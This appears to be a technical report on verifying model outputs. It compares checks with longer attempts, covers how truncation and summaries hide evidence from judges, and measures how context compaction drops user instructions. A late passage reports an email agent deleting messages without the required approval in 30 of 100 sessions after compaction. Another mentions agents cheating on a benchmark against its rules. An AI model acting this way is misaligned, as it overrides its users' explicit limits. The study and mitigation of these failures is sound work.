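*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared a second pass with a longer first attempt, using Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model. In the two-pass setup, the model had up to 4,096 tokens for its first attempt at each question and up to 4,096 more for a second call. In the second call, the model was instructed to carry out at least two specific checks, such as substituting the answer back into the problem, and to change the answer only if a check failed. In a selective version, a small classifier read the question and the first attempt and decided whether to make the second call. The longer first attempt was a single call of up to 8,192 tokens.

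The token counts below cover both calls and any extra call needed to extract a final answer, but not the classifier. Harmful flips are given as a share of all questions.

| Questions | Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | Short attempt | 59.0% | 4,313 | none |
| | Short attempt, always checked | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| | Short attempt, selectively checked | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
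| | Long attempt | 76.0% | 5,124 | none |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Short attempt | 93.4% | 1,180 | none |
| | Short attempt, always checked | 93.4% | 2,932 | 1.25% |
| | Short attempt, selectively checked | 94.5% | 1,335 | 0% |
| | Long attempt | 94.5% | 1,157 | none |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | Short attempt | 76.5% | 2,234 | none |
| | Short attempt, always checked | 72.3% | 4,794 | 5.9% |
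| | Vote of five | 78.4% | 11,343 | 1.6% |

On competition maths, selective checking used 26.8% fewer tokens after the first attempt than checking everything, and it more than halved the harmful flips. It was also 0.8 points more accurate, but that difference could be due to chance. The long attempt was about as accurate as selective checking and used 28% fewer tokens in total.

The long attempt did well because 45.4% of the short attempts had hit their token limit. Only 12% of those gave a right answer, and always checking raised that to 49%. Of the attempts that had finished, 98.2% were already right, and always checking lowered that to 97.8%. So the second pass mostly completed interrupted work, which a higher limit did with fewer tokens. Doubling the limit raised average token use by only 19%, since a model that finishes early doesn't use the remaining tokens.

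The selective version checked only 3% of the grade-school problems, where few attempts reached the length limit. On the common-sense questions, the second pass introduced more errors than it corrected. Voting over five attempts did help there, but it took five times as much compute as a single attempt.

Qwen3-4B is a small model, and 4,096 tokens is a tight limit for competition maths. Yang and colleagues, by comparison, allowed 131,072 tokens per maths attempt. When few attempts hit the limit, a second pass has much less to repair. It would have to find real mistakes in finished work, and these experiments give little reason to expect a model to do that by rereading its own answer.

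### Checkers that give a score and checkers that write

A scoring checker, or discriminative verifier, is a classifier trained to read the question and the answer in one pass and output a single number. A reasoning checker, or generative verifier, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which can take longer than solving the problem did.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared a scoring checker with a reasoning checker on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for US school students. A 32B model wrote the attempts. The scoring checker was a 1.5B model trained to rank right solutions above wrong ones, and the reasoning checker, Heimdall, was a 32B model. The table gives the average cost per problem for 32 attempts.

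| Step | Arithmetic operations (FLOPs) | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 32 attempts | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring all 32 | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.66 seconds |
| Reasoning about each one once | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | not available |
| Reasoning about each one twice | about 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

Scoring added 2% to the computation and about 0.1% to the time. Picking the highest-scoring attempt was less accurate than a plain majority vote (60.8% against 66.6%). With 32 attempts, there is a good chance that a wrong one gets a very high score. Weighting each attempt's vote by its score raised accuracy to 68.8%, and a variant that penalised answers with few votes reached 69.1%.

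With the same total budget, these combined methods did better than the reasoning checker below about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 22.5 minutes per problem, which is roughly enough to write 32 attempts. At 13.8 minutes they led by 15.3 points, because reasoning checks left less of the budget for attempts. Above about 22.5 minutes, extra attempts added little and the reasoning checker did better.

Heimdall uses more compute than the scoring checker partly because it has about 20 times as many parameters. But training the scoring checker took more than 11,000 problems with graded solutions. If a program can't grade a service's answers, people would have to label that many examples, and the service couldn't easily pick an answer by vote either.

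### Budgets too small for a check

A check can use up the tokens needed for the answer. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) tested two systems using GPT-5.4 mini on 1,000 finance questions under 14 token budgets. One system retrieved evidence and answered in a single call. The other planned its searches, drafted an answer, and checked the draft's citations, arithmetic and units. Larger budgets also allowed it further drafts and repairs. The budgets counted an input token as 0.17 of an output token to reflect prices.

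| Budget, in output-equivalent tokens | Single call | Planning and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 250 and 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

At 1,000 tokens, planning left almost no room for an answer. At 1,500 tokens and above, planning and checking scored three to five points higher. At GPT-5.4 mini's prices, 1,500 tokens cost less than a cent, so this threshold matters mainly to very cheap services.

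The checks may have contributed little to that lead. At 1,500 tokens the system could write only one draft and make no repairs, so a failed check couldn't lead to a better answer. The early advantage must have come from planning the searches, and it hardly grew once repairs became possible. The experiment also didn't test a longer attempt, because the single call could never write more than 256 tokens and a larger budget only gave it more evidence to read.

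Reasoning before answering can lower accuracy when tokens are limited. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on grade-school maths and found that answering directly within 256 tokens gave 87.0% accuracy. Reasoning first was less accurate even with twice as many tokens, because the model often ran out of tokens before it finished.

### Cheaper selection rules and stronger models

Before paying for a judge, a developer should see how well a free rule works. Yang and colleagues had five low-cost models make three attempts at each task and then pick the best one. On maths, the models picked a right answer in 186 of 292 cases, and a majority vote on the same attempts was right in 182. The difference could be chance, and voting cost 12% to 21% less. On programming tasks, choosing programs by running them on the examples supplied with each task gave 453 right submissions out of 500, compared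 with 376 when the models chose. Many of the models' failures came from calls that returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the models' total to 437 at no extra cost.

Another alternative to checking an answer is to have a stronger model answer once. The table shows results on 60 hard maths problems for Claude Opus 5.5 and the low-cost DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

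| Procedure | Right answers out of 60 | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, one attempt | 46 | $0.051 |
| Flash, vote of three | 50 | $0.144 |
| Flash, three attempts and a judge | 52 | $0.176 |
| Opus 5.5, one attempt | 57 | $0.103 |

At these prices, Opus was cheaper and more accurate than voting or judging with Flash. At DeepSeek's off-peak rates, which are about half as high, the two Flash methods cost less than Opus but were still less accurate. Flash solved 99 of 100 programming tasks with one attempt at each, at 1.3 cents per task, so a check could improve almost nothing.

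### A procedure for choosing

These results suggest an order of work, starting with the cheapest improvements.

1. Run the current system on a labelled sample. Count the attempts that hit the output limit or gave an unreadable answer. Raise the limit and clarify the format until accuracy stops improving.
2. Try a stronger model answering once, and record its full cost.
3. If the answers are easy to compare, try a vote of three or five. If running code or looking something up can choose between attempts, try that as well.
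4. Add a check to the best option so far. Compare it with spending the same total on the answer, counting retries and failed calls. Try a scoring checker first if one is available, and a reasoning checker if extra attempts have stopped helping.
5. If the check can change answers, count repairs and harmful flips separately. Keep the original answer unless the check finds a specific fault, and decide beforehand what happens when the check returns nothing.
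6. Test the winner on new questions, because the best of several options on one sample usually looks better than it is.

The order matters because a better first attempt leaves fewer errors for a check to catch. In the running example, the strong check costs $200 a day and prevents $500 in losses. Suppose a longer first attempt reduces the errors from 100 to 60 for an extra cent per answer, or $10 a day. That prevents $200 in losses. The strong check still costs $200, but it now prevents only $300 in losses.

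### When to buy a check at equal accuracy

A check that stops a wrong answer but can't repair it doesn't raise accuracy. Iyengar found that filtering single attempts at software repairs through a checker cut the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct repairs. But the checker would also have stopped some bad repairs, so it could still be worth using where a bad repair does much more damage than a missing one. In the running example, the strong check adds no right answers to the original 900, and all of its value comes from withholding the 100 wrong ones.

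A check can also bring in new evidence, such as a current tax table, which neither longer reasoning nor a vote would supply.

Some services also need to show a client or an auditor what they checked. Dip and colleagues recommend selective checking for such cases, even though a longer attempt was cheaper in their tests. They suggest recording whether the check found an arithmetic error or a missed condition, and whether the answer changed. A reasoning checker's explanation gives a person more to examine than a scoring checker's number, although the explanation may be wrong. A test or calculation is better evidence because someone else can run it again.

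## When a document is cut before the checker reads it

A checker can compare an answer only with the evidence it receives. A stored document usually passes through several programs before it reaches the checker's prompt, and any of them may truncate it, or shorten it to fit a limit. The checker returns a verdict in the same format whether it read all of the document or a tenth of it. Using a model with a million-token context window doesn't prevent truncation, because a script or default setting may impose a much lower limit.

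### How evidence gets lost

The simplest cut is a character limit per passage. To save tokens, a developer might write a script that keeps only the first 1,500 characters of each passage. Longer passages lose their ends, so the limit does the most harm to answers that cite them.

Other software removes part of the input, such as the oldest messages or some in the middle, once the total exceeds a limit. If a user uploaded a contract at the start of a long conversation, dropping the oldest messages removes the contract and keeps the small talk that followed it.

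Many systems also select text on purpose, by splitting documents into chunks, ranking the chunks by relevance to the question, and passing on the top few. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, tested a system that splits research papers into chunks of about 512 tokens and passes on the best five, or roughly 2,560 tokens of evidence per question. Ranking saves much reading, but it can miss a passage that determines whether an answer is right if the passage doesn't resemble the question. Suppose a tenant asks whether a lease allows dogs. The clause on pets will rank high, but a schedule at the back that exempts certain buildings from that clause may mention neither dogs nor pets, and so may never reach the checker.

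Chunk boundaries can also separate a rule from its exception or a number from its unit, so developers usually let neighbouring chunks overlap. With fixed-length chunks and an overlap of 50 tokens, the figure Cochran used, any statement of up to 50 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk. A longer statement may not, and a chunk that begins "This does not apply to them" is of little use if "them" refers to something a page earlier. Cochran's software also took account of headings when splitting and added context to each chunk.

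The checker may reject a right answer if the cut removes the sentence that supports it, and may accept a wrong answer if the cut removes an exception that makes it wrong.

### Software that fails and software that cuts

When an input is too long, some software stops with an error and some shortens the input and carries on. OpenAI's truncation setting has offered both options. According to OpenAI's *Get input token counts*, the default value, "disabled", makes a request fail if the input exceeds the context window, while "auto" drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. OpenAI now marks the setting as deprecated, which usually means developers should stop relying on it.

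The description of "auto" has also changed. OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, the documentation for a Java library, gives an older description, in which "auto" drops items from the middle of the conversation. A developer who had read only that version would expect a document at the start of the conversation to be kept, but under the current description it is dropped first.

On some models, "auto" can start cutting before the window is full, because the software first subtracts the model's maximum output from its input limit. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users measured a loss that this rule doesn't seem to explain. "Auto" cut a text for GPT-5.2 from 136,958 tokens to 72,002, a loss of nearly half. One user put the model's limits at 272,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output, which would leave 144,000 tokens, enough for the whole text.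 When another user split a text of about the same length into two messages, each under 70,000 tokens, nothing was cut.

Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, gives developers a similar choice. *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes an "AUTO" setting that splits documents into chunks, ranks them and drops the least relevant until the text fits. The setting never drops the last few messages, and returns an error if those alone are too long. According to Cohere's *chat v1*, the "OFF" setting drops nothing, and a request that is too long fails.

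Ollama, a program for running models on your own computer, needs more care because its default limit can be very low. Ollama's *Context length* gives a default of about 4,000 tokens on machines with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory, 32,000 with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that. It recommends at least 64,000 for tasks such as web search and coding. Ollama's *FAQ* instead gives a default of 4,096 tokens for all machines, so a developer should check the actual limit with the command "ollama ps". At a limit of 4,096, the judge in the running example could read about a fifth of its 19,000 tokens.

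Ollama's library for the Go programming language has one option that cuts the chat history when the prompt is too long, and another that shifts the history instead of returning an error. Its documentation doesn't give the default for either. *Ollama truncating input prompt context size* includes a user's log from October 2025 that shows a prompt being cut. The user had set a limit of 8,192 tokens in a separate program that sent prompts to Ollama, but Ollama was still using 4,096. It shortened a 4,339-token prompt and wrote a warning in its own log, where the other program's users would be unlikely to look. According to the user, the cut removed part of the instructions and the model began making things up.

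### A cut that reversed a comparison

Cochran compared two systems that answered the same 13 questions about 24 research papers. One searched the papers for relevant passages and answered from those, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In the other, a model first rewrote the papers as linked wiki pages, and an agent browsed those pages to answer each question. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the answers in both.

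To find out how well the citations supported the answers, Cochran had Opus split each answer into separate claims. GPT-5.4 then read each claim that had a citation, along with the cited passages, and marked the claim as supported, partly supported, contradicted or unsupported.

The script that sent the passages to GPT-5.4 cut each one at 1,500 characters. The retrieval system cited chunks of about 2,500 characters, while the wiki system cited excerpts of about 430. The cut therefore affected 128 of the retrieval system's 132 cited claims and none of the wiki's 241. The whole analysis cost about $2 in model calls, so the limit can't have saved much money.

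| System and run | Passages | Supported | Unsupported | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, original | cut | 18.9% | 34.1% | not applicable |
| Retrieval, rerun | cut | 22.7% | 36.4% | 19 of 132 |
| Retrieval, rerun | full | 53.8% | 12.1% | 57 of 132 |
| Wiki, original | full | 40.2% | 6.2% | not applicable |
| Wiki, rerun | full | 41.5% | 7.1% | 24 of 241 |

In the original results, the wiki's claims were supported about twice as often as the retrieval system's. Cochran suggested this was because rewriting papers as wiki pages states the evidence as claims, and recommended the wiki where citations matter. When the checker read full passages, the retrieval system's claims were supported more often than the wiki's, and Cochran withdrew both the explanation and the recommendation.

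Cutting the passages lowered the supported rate. A language model can give different verdicts on the same input from one run to the next, so some verdicts would have changed even without restoring the full passages. Repeating the check on the same shortened passages changed 19 verdicts and raised the supported rate by 3.8 percentage points. Restoring the full passages raised it by another 31 points, far more than ordinary variation would produce.

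You can't tell how much a cut distorted the results by counting the claims it affected. Cochran also tested a version of the retrieval system that broke each question into smaller ones. The cut affected 200 of that version's 219 cited claims, but giving the checker the full passages raised the supported rate only from 19.2% to 32.4%. The distortion depends on where the supporting text is, so the only way to correct the results is to rerun the check on the full text.

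### How a human check found the error

Cochran discovered the cut by comparing GPT-5.4's original verdicts with those of two human annotators. The annotators read the full passages and labelled 100 of the cited claims, 50 from each system. They agreed with each other on whether a claim was supported in 94 cases, but GPT-5.4's verdicts matched one annotator's in only 54 cases and the other's in only 50. The mismatch was greatest for claims from the retrieval system.

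Both annotators found support for 14 of the retrieval system's claims for which GPT-5.4 had found none. All 14 cited a passage longer than 1,500 characters. For 13 of the claims, some key terms appeared in the passage only after the cut. When given the full passages, GPT-5.4 marked ten of the 14 claims as supported and four as partly supported.

Repeating the check could not have exposed this error, because five calls put to a vote would all have used the same shortened passages. A second model would have received them too. GPT-5.4 also changed only 10% to 14% of its verdicts when Cochran repeated a check on the same input. The annotators found the problem because they had the full text. If Cochran had given them the shortened passages, they might well have agreed with GPT-5.4.

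The correction doesn't show that the retrieval system is better. By the annotators' labels, 78% of its cited claims were supported, compared with 78% or 86% of the wiki's, depending on the annotator. Even with full passages, GPT-5.4 agreed with the annotators in only 69 and 65 cases, below the standard Cochran had set in advance. It was stricter than the annotators about what counts as full support. The wiki's citations also link to rewritten pages, so a supported claim may still misstate the original paper if the rewriting introduced a mistake.

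### "No support found" and "no support exists"

A checker that reports no support has established only that it found none in the text it read. The source may still contain support that a cut removed or that the checker overlooked. Let *q* be the share of claims that the source supports, *v* the chance that the supporting text is in the part the checker reads, and *d* the chance that the checker recognises it there. If the checker never finds support that doesn't exist, then among claims marked "no support found", the share that do have support is

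*q*(1 − *vd*) ÷ (*q*(1 − *vd*) + 1 − *q*).

In the running example, suppose each of the 900 right answers has support in a source document, the 100 wrong ones have none, and the checker recognises support 95% of the time.

| | Checker reads everything | Cut removes the support for 40% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers marked "no support found" | 45 | 387 |
| Wrong answers marked "no support found" | 100 | 100 |
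| Share of these verdicts that fall on right answers | 31% | 79% |
| Loss from withholding right answers | $45 | $387 |

The checker catches every wrong answer in both columns, so a developer who tested it only on wrong answers would not notice the cut. The cut raises the false-reject rate, but the developer can measure this only if the people labelling the sample read the full documents.

Claims with no citation need their own category because the checker had nothing to read. Cochran's scoring automatically marked them as unsupported. Among cited claims, 12.1% of the retrieval system's were unsupported, compared with 7.1% of the wiki's. When uncited claims also count as unsupported, the order reverses (22.7% against 29.1%) because the wiki left more of its claims uncited. Both comparisons are correct, but the second combines claims that failed a check with claims that were never checked.

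### A record with missing entries

In Cochran's study, missing text led to false rejects. Missing evidence can also lead to false accepts. For example, a checker may accept a rule as still in force because the list of replaced rules is incomplete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* with RFCs, the numbered documents that set out internet standards. When a new RFC replaces an old one, the publisher records the replacement in an index.

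For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote an answer that cited the old document after it had been replaced. Four models judged the answers using the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement, so the judges had to infer it. A judge got credit only if it gave replacement as the reason the citation was wrong.

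In some tests the judges also had a line from the record stating whether the cited document was in force. With a correct record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, about as many as a simple lookup would. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught, with the record line presented in different ways.

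| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Marked as an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the damaged record than with no record, although it had the same two abstracts in both cases. The judges passed most of the missed answers without comment. When the researchers repeated the test with a different random half of the replacements deleted, every judge again caught fewer.

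The phrase "no replacement recorded" is true even when the record is missing an entry, but it helped little. An explicit warning restored most of the lost catches for three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced, the same number as with no record. It flagged none when the record was presented as reliable. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges probably went back to relying on the abstracts instead of weighing them against the record.

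The judges had reason to trust the record, since nothing in the original prompt suggested that entries were missing. Shah and colleagues tested only whole documents, with 24 deleted entries at a time, and a new RFC often repeats much of the old one's title and abstract. In a collection of contracts, where an amendment may look nothing like the agreement it changes, a judge might catch fewer replacements even without a record. A service that gives its checker such a record should still find out how complete it is, and test the checker on entries the record leaves out.

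### Whether models notice that evidence is missing

A checker that recognised gaps in its evidence could report them. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren and colleagues studied this ability in question-answering models. They called a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. A rater can judge this without knowing the right answer. Leading models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Combining a rating of the context's sufficiency with the model's confidence helped to decide when the model should abstain.

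Those models are now old, but later ones have the same weakness to varying degrees. Some of the judges that Pavlíček and colleagues tested still gave definite verdicts after losing all the relevant evidence. Shah and colleagues also tested letting judges report that the record and the documents disagreed, or that they couldn't confirm whether a document was current. On the 24 deleted replacements, Gemini used this option 14 times, Gemma three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Claude never. So Gemini could often detect the conflict when it had a way to report it. The test was exploratory and used one wording, and a clearer option might have worked better.

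Models don't always defer to bad information. Shah and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer. But a model may find a clean cut harder to notice than a conflicting answer. A passage that stops at the end of a paragraph looks finished, unlike one that stops in the middle of a word. The model can't tell from the text alone that another forty pages followed, unless the part it reads refers to them.

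### Tests and safeguards

Ordinary code can detect most cuts more reliably than a model can. The basic test is to compare how much the developer supplied with how much the model read. OpenAI's *Counting tokens* describes a service that returns the exact number of input tokens before a request goes to the model. One forum user noticed the cut to GPT-5.2's input in the usage figures returned with the response, and another confirmed it by running this count with "auto" and with "disabled". According to Ollama's *Generate a chat message*, each response includes the number of tokens in the prompt. The page doesn't specify whether Ollama counts them before or after a cut, but a developer can find out by sending a prompt that is too long.

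The count has to start from the stored document. In Cochran's case the script shortened the passages before sending them, so OpenAI's count would have matched the prompt even though text was missing. A developer should record the length of each passage at the source and again in the finished prompt. If a system selects chunks on purpose, these lengths will always differ, so the system should instead record which chunks it passed on and treat the rest as unread.

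The second safeguard is to make the software fail when text doesn't fit, by choosing settings such as "disabled" or "OFF" and adding a line to any custom scripts that stops the check if the lengths don't match. A failed check is inconvenient, but the developer finds out about it. The service can then use a model with a larger window or divide the document into overlapping parts and check each one. It can report that a claim has no support in the document only if the checker has read every part and found none. Even then, a claim that depends on two distant passages may need another check that includes both.

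A planted fact tests the whole path from document to verdict. The developer inserts an invented statement, such as "The archive room in Building 7 has 43 shelves", after the suspected cut and asks the checker whether the document supports it. The model can't know an invented fact from training. The developer then moves the sentence to the first paragraph and asks again. If the checker finds it there but not in the later position, either the later text never reached the model or the model overlooked it. The token count will usually show which.

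Repeating the test at different positions locates the cut. If the software removes text from one end, each test can halve the remaining range, so eight tests on a 19,000-token document narrow it to about 75 tokens. Input for all eight costs less than two cents on Haiku 5.5. If the software may drop the middle, the developer should plant facts throughout the document. If the software ranks chunks, some planted facts should decide the answer but share few words with the question, like the exemption in the lease. These tests belong in the regular test suite, because a software update can change the limit or which part is removed.

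Finally, the checker needs a verdict for cases where it could not read everything.

| What the checker found | It read the whole document | It read only part |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Supported | Supported by the part it read |
| A contradiction | Contradicted | Contradicted by the part it read |
| Neither | No support in the document | Evidence incomplete |

Positive findings from a partial reading also need a qualification, because the unread part may change their meaning. In Cochran's original run, GPT-5.4 marked a claim as contradicted on the grounds that the claim gave a hazard ratio (a comparison of how fast events occur in two groups) of 1.38 and the cited table gave 1.37. The table contained both figures, for two definitions of the outcome, and the answer had reported both correctly.

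The program that counts the text, rather than the judge, should assign "evidence incomplete", since most judges in Shah and colleagues' test rarely reported a gap even when they had the option. The program can also pass on the number of unread tokens, so that the service can retry the check with the missing text before sending the answer to a person, which usually costs much more.

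## When a summary leaves out what the checker needs

Comparing lengths can reveal that software cut a document, but it doesn't help with a summary, which is supposed to be shorter than its source. The summary may be the output that needs checking, or a service may have supplied it in place of a long document to save tokens. In both cases, the summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate.

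Suppose a shop's policy reads: "Customers can return goods within 30 days. Sale items are final." A summary keeps the first sentence word for word and leaves out the second. A customer asks about a coat bought in a sale, and the model answers that the shop will take it back. A checker that has only the summary will accept this answer, although the policy contradicts it.

Omissions are harder to detect than inventions because missing information leaves nothing in the output to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. A checker can find inventions by taking each sentence of the summary and looking for support in the source. To find omissions, it has to go through the source, decide which facts are important, and see whether the summary covers each one. A summary of a hospital stay may have ten sentences, while the patient's record has hundreds.

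Omissions can also be more common than inventions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patient records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 inventions. The gap was much smaller in an evaluation of GPT-4's emergency department summaries, where 47% had omissions and 42% had inventions.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, also depend on summaries. When an agent's history nears the limit of the context window, the software usually has a model summarise the history and replaces it with the summary. Developers call this compaction. Afterwards, the agent and any checker that reads its working history have only the summary of the earlier work.

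Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give a short argument for why this must sometimes fail. Suppose two different histories, *H*₁ and *H*₂, produce the same summary:

*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), although *H*₁ ≠ *H*₂.

If two histories produce the same summary, a model that reads only the summary can't tell which history it came from. When a later question has a different right answer for each history, no single answer can be right for both. For example, one user may ask an agent to clean up an inbox, and another may ask for the same thing but add "but delete nothing until I confirm". If both summaries read "Task: clean up the inbox", the agent can't tell which user it is serving.

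Such pairs must exist when the summary is short enough, because there are then more possible histories than possible summaries. Ten independent yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 histories. A summary with room for only five has 32 possible versions, so each version stands for 32 histories on average. A summariser given the questions in advance could keep the right five facts, but it has to write the summary before anyone asks them.

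In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) compare summarizing a history to a standard problem in computer science. In that problem, one person knows the history and sends a single message to another, who must answer a question using only that message. The length of the shortest message that keeps errors below a chosen rate is called the problem's one-way communication complexity. They prove that the minimum length of a summary is the same, so existing results about messages also apply to summaries.

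One of their examples is an agent that records which outside software packages a project uses. Later, the user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. The list could name any package, so the summary has to identify the project's whole set. For *N* packages out of *U* possible ones, that takes at least

*N* × log₂(*U* ÷ *N*) bits.

With 200 packages out of a million, the minimum is about 2,460 bits, while a list of 20-bit identification numbers takes 4,000. A summary that can answer every such question is therefore not much shorter than the list.

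Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, on a list of 15,000 web addresses. They stated in the prompt that later questions would be only about whether a given address was in the list. After compaction, the model got 50.5% to 55.5% of the answers wrong across three runs, no better than guessing. With the full list in view, it got 2% wrong. The summaries described the kinds of address in the list. A Bloom filter (a compact data structure for checking whether an item is in a set) of the same size would have got about a third wrong, so the summaries' short length explains only part of the failure.

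The theory covers a single compaction. Further compactions can only make things worse, because each one starts from what the previous one kept.

### What agents lose when they summarise their work

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how often summaries drop users' instructions in 44 real sessions with coding agents. One language model extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and another judged whether the next summary kept them. The summaries dropped 19% of the instructions, or 24.5% according to a judge from a different model family. They dropped only 6.2% of the instructions about which features to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summariser keeps what the agent needs to continue the task, and an agent can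 continue without an instruction to leave a certain folder alone.

They also followed agents through repeated compactions on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. The task starts with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary has dropped a rule, nothing in the agent's context restores it. Part of the rise may come from the mix of models, since most of the late summaries come from models that compact often. The models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51 rules per summary on average and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73, even though the prompt asked for a summary that kept the user's constraints.

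Standard benchmarks mostly don't detect this problem. The agent's goal stays the same throughout, no user adds instructions, and the agent's work is saved in files that it can read again. The score usually depends on the finished product, which may work even if the agent broke a rule while making it. In Salle and colleagues' tests, two models with million-token context windows scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens.

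Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. They studied what they call side constraints, instructions about how a model carries out a task that don't change its goal. They inserted 15 such rules into long chats, records of tool use and research sessions, and also collected 126 rules from real software projects. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, ran a smaller test with 20 project rules in an invented conversation.

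| Study | Rules | Where they appeared | Kept in the first summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zahn and Chana | 20 project rules | 88-turn conversation | 91% |
| Salle and colleagues | 269 user instructions | real coding sessions | 81% |
| Salle and colleagues | 3 rules against cheating | long programming tasks | about 69% |
| Wang and colleagues | 126 existing rules | coding records of about 104,000 tokens | at most 28.6% |
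| Wang and colleagues | 15 inserted rules | histories of 100,000 tokens or more | 17% on average |

Length explains some of these differences. Zahn and Chana's conversation had only 23,000 characters, and in one of Wang and colleagues' settings about 90% of rules survived when the history was cut to 10,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues also mostly used smaller open models, and usually stated each inserted rule once, at the start of a history about other things. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the setting and the prompt, so a service has to measure the loss on its own histories.

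In Zahn and Chana's test, the share of rules kept fell from 91% after one compaction to 62% after two and 46% after three. Many of the rules replaced a common default, for example by setting a limit of seven retries where three is usual. An agent that loses such a rule uses the default, and its work looks normal.

Wang and colleagues tested the consequences by asking an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards. The summary had dropped the rule in 28 of those 30. When the user's first message after compaction repeated the rule, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail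 and spam. Salle and colleagues found no such effect of compaction on cheating in ProgramBench, where the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

A checker that reads the same summary can't catch these deletions, because they look like the task the user requested. The checker needs the user's original messages to judge whether an agent followed its instructions.

### Storing rules and exact values separately

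Wang and colleagues' remedy is to record the rules without relying on the summariser. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and copies any lasting rule into a separate list, which the software adds to the end of every summary. This kept 90% to 95% of the inserted rules. The researchers also used two-choice questions to test whether models would follow the rules. Models chose the compliant answer about 54% of the time with the summary alone, which is close to chance, and 93.4% to 96.3% of the time with the list added.

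Maintaining the list takes little compute because the small model reads only what the user wrote. Processing a history of 100,000 tokens took at most 13 seconds. Asking the summariser to preserve such rules helped much less, and on the long chats it still kept fewer than 40% of them.

However, a model can break a rule it has in front of it, as the 13 inbox sessions show. The list also misses rules that come from elsewhere, such as a notice in a file the agent opened. A developer who uses this method should add those rules separately and remove any the user later withdraws.

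Exact values also belong outside the summary. Zahn and Chana had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 drug measurements into a summary of about 3,000 characters, or about one and a half characters per measurement. When they asked for 20 of the values, the model gave 8 correctly and replied that it didn't have the other 12. A database that stored each value under the drug's name and the type of measurement returned all 20.

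These measurements were already in a regular format. With ordinary prose, a model would have to extract the values and could make mistakes. Each database entry should therefore include the original sentence and its location, so a checker can confirm the value. The summary can then describe the general pattern and refer to the database for numbers, dates and names. If a checker reports that a summary lacks a value, the service should record "evidence incomplete", as it would if the checker had read only part of a document.

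### Finding what a summary left out

When the output being checked is itself a summary, someone has to decide which missing facts matter. OmitEHR, a system by Lin and colleagues, checks the part of a hospital discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. It learns which facts matter from clinicians' past summaries.

The researchers trained a small model on data from 5,000 hospital admissions, with 2.9 million sentences of notes. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence by whether its content appeared in the clinician's summary, and the small model learned to predict those labels. For a new patient, the small model ranks every sentence in the notes. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the top 100, and the system flags any that are missing.

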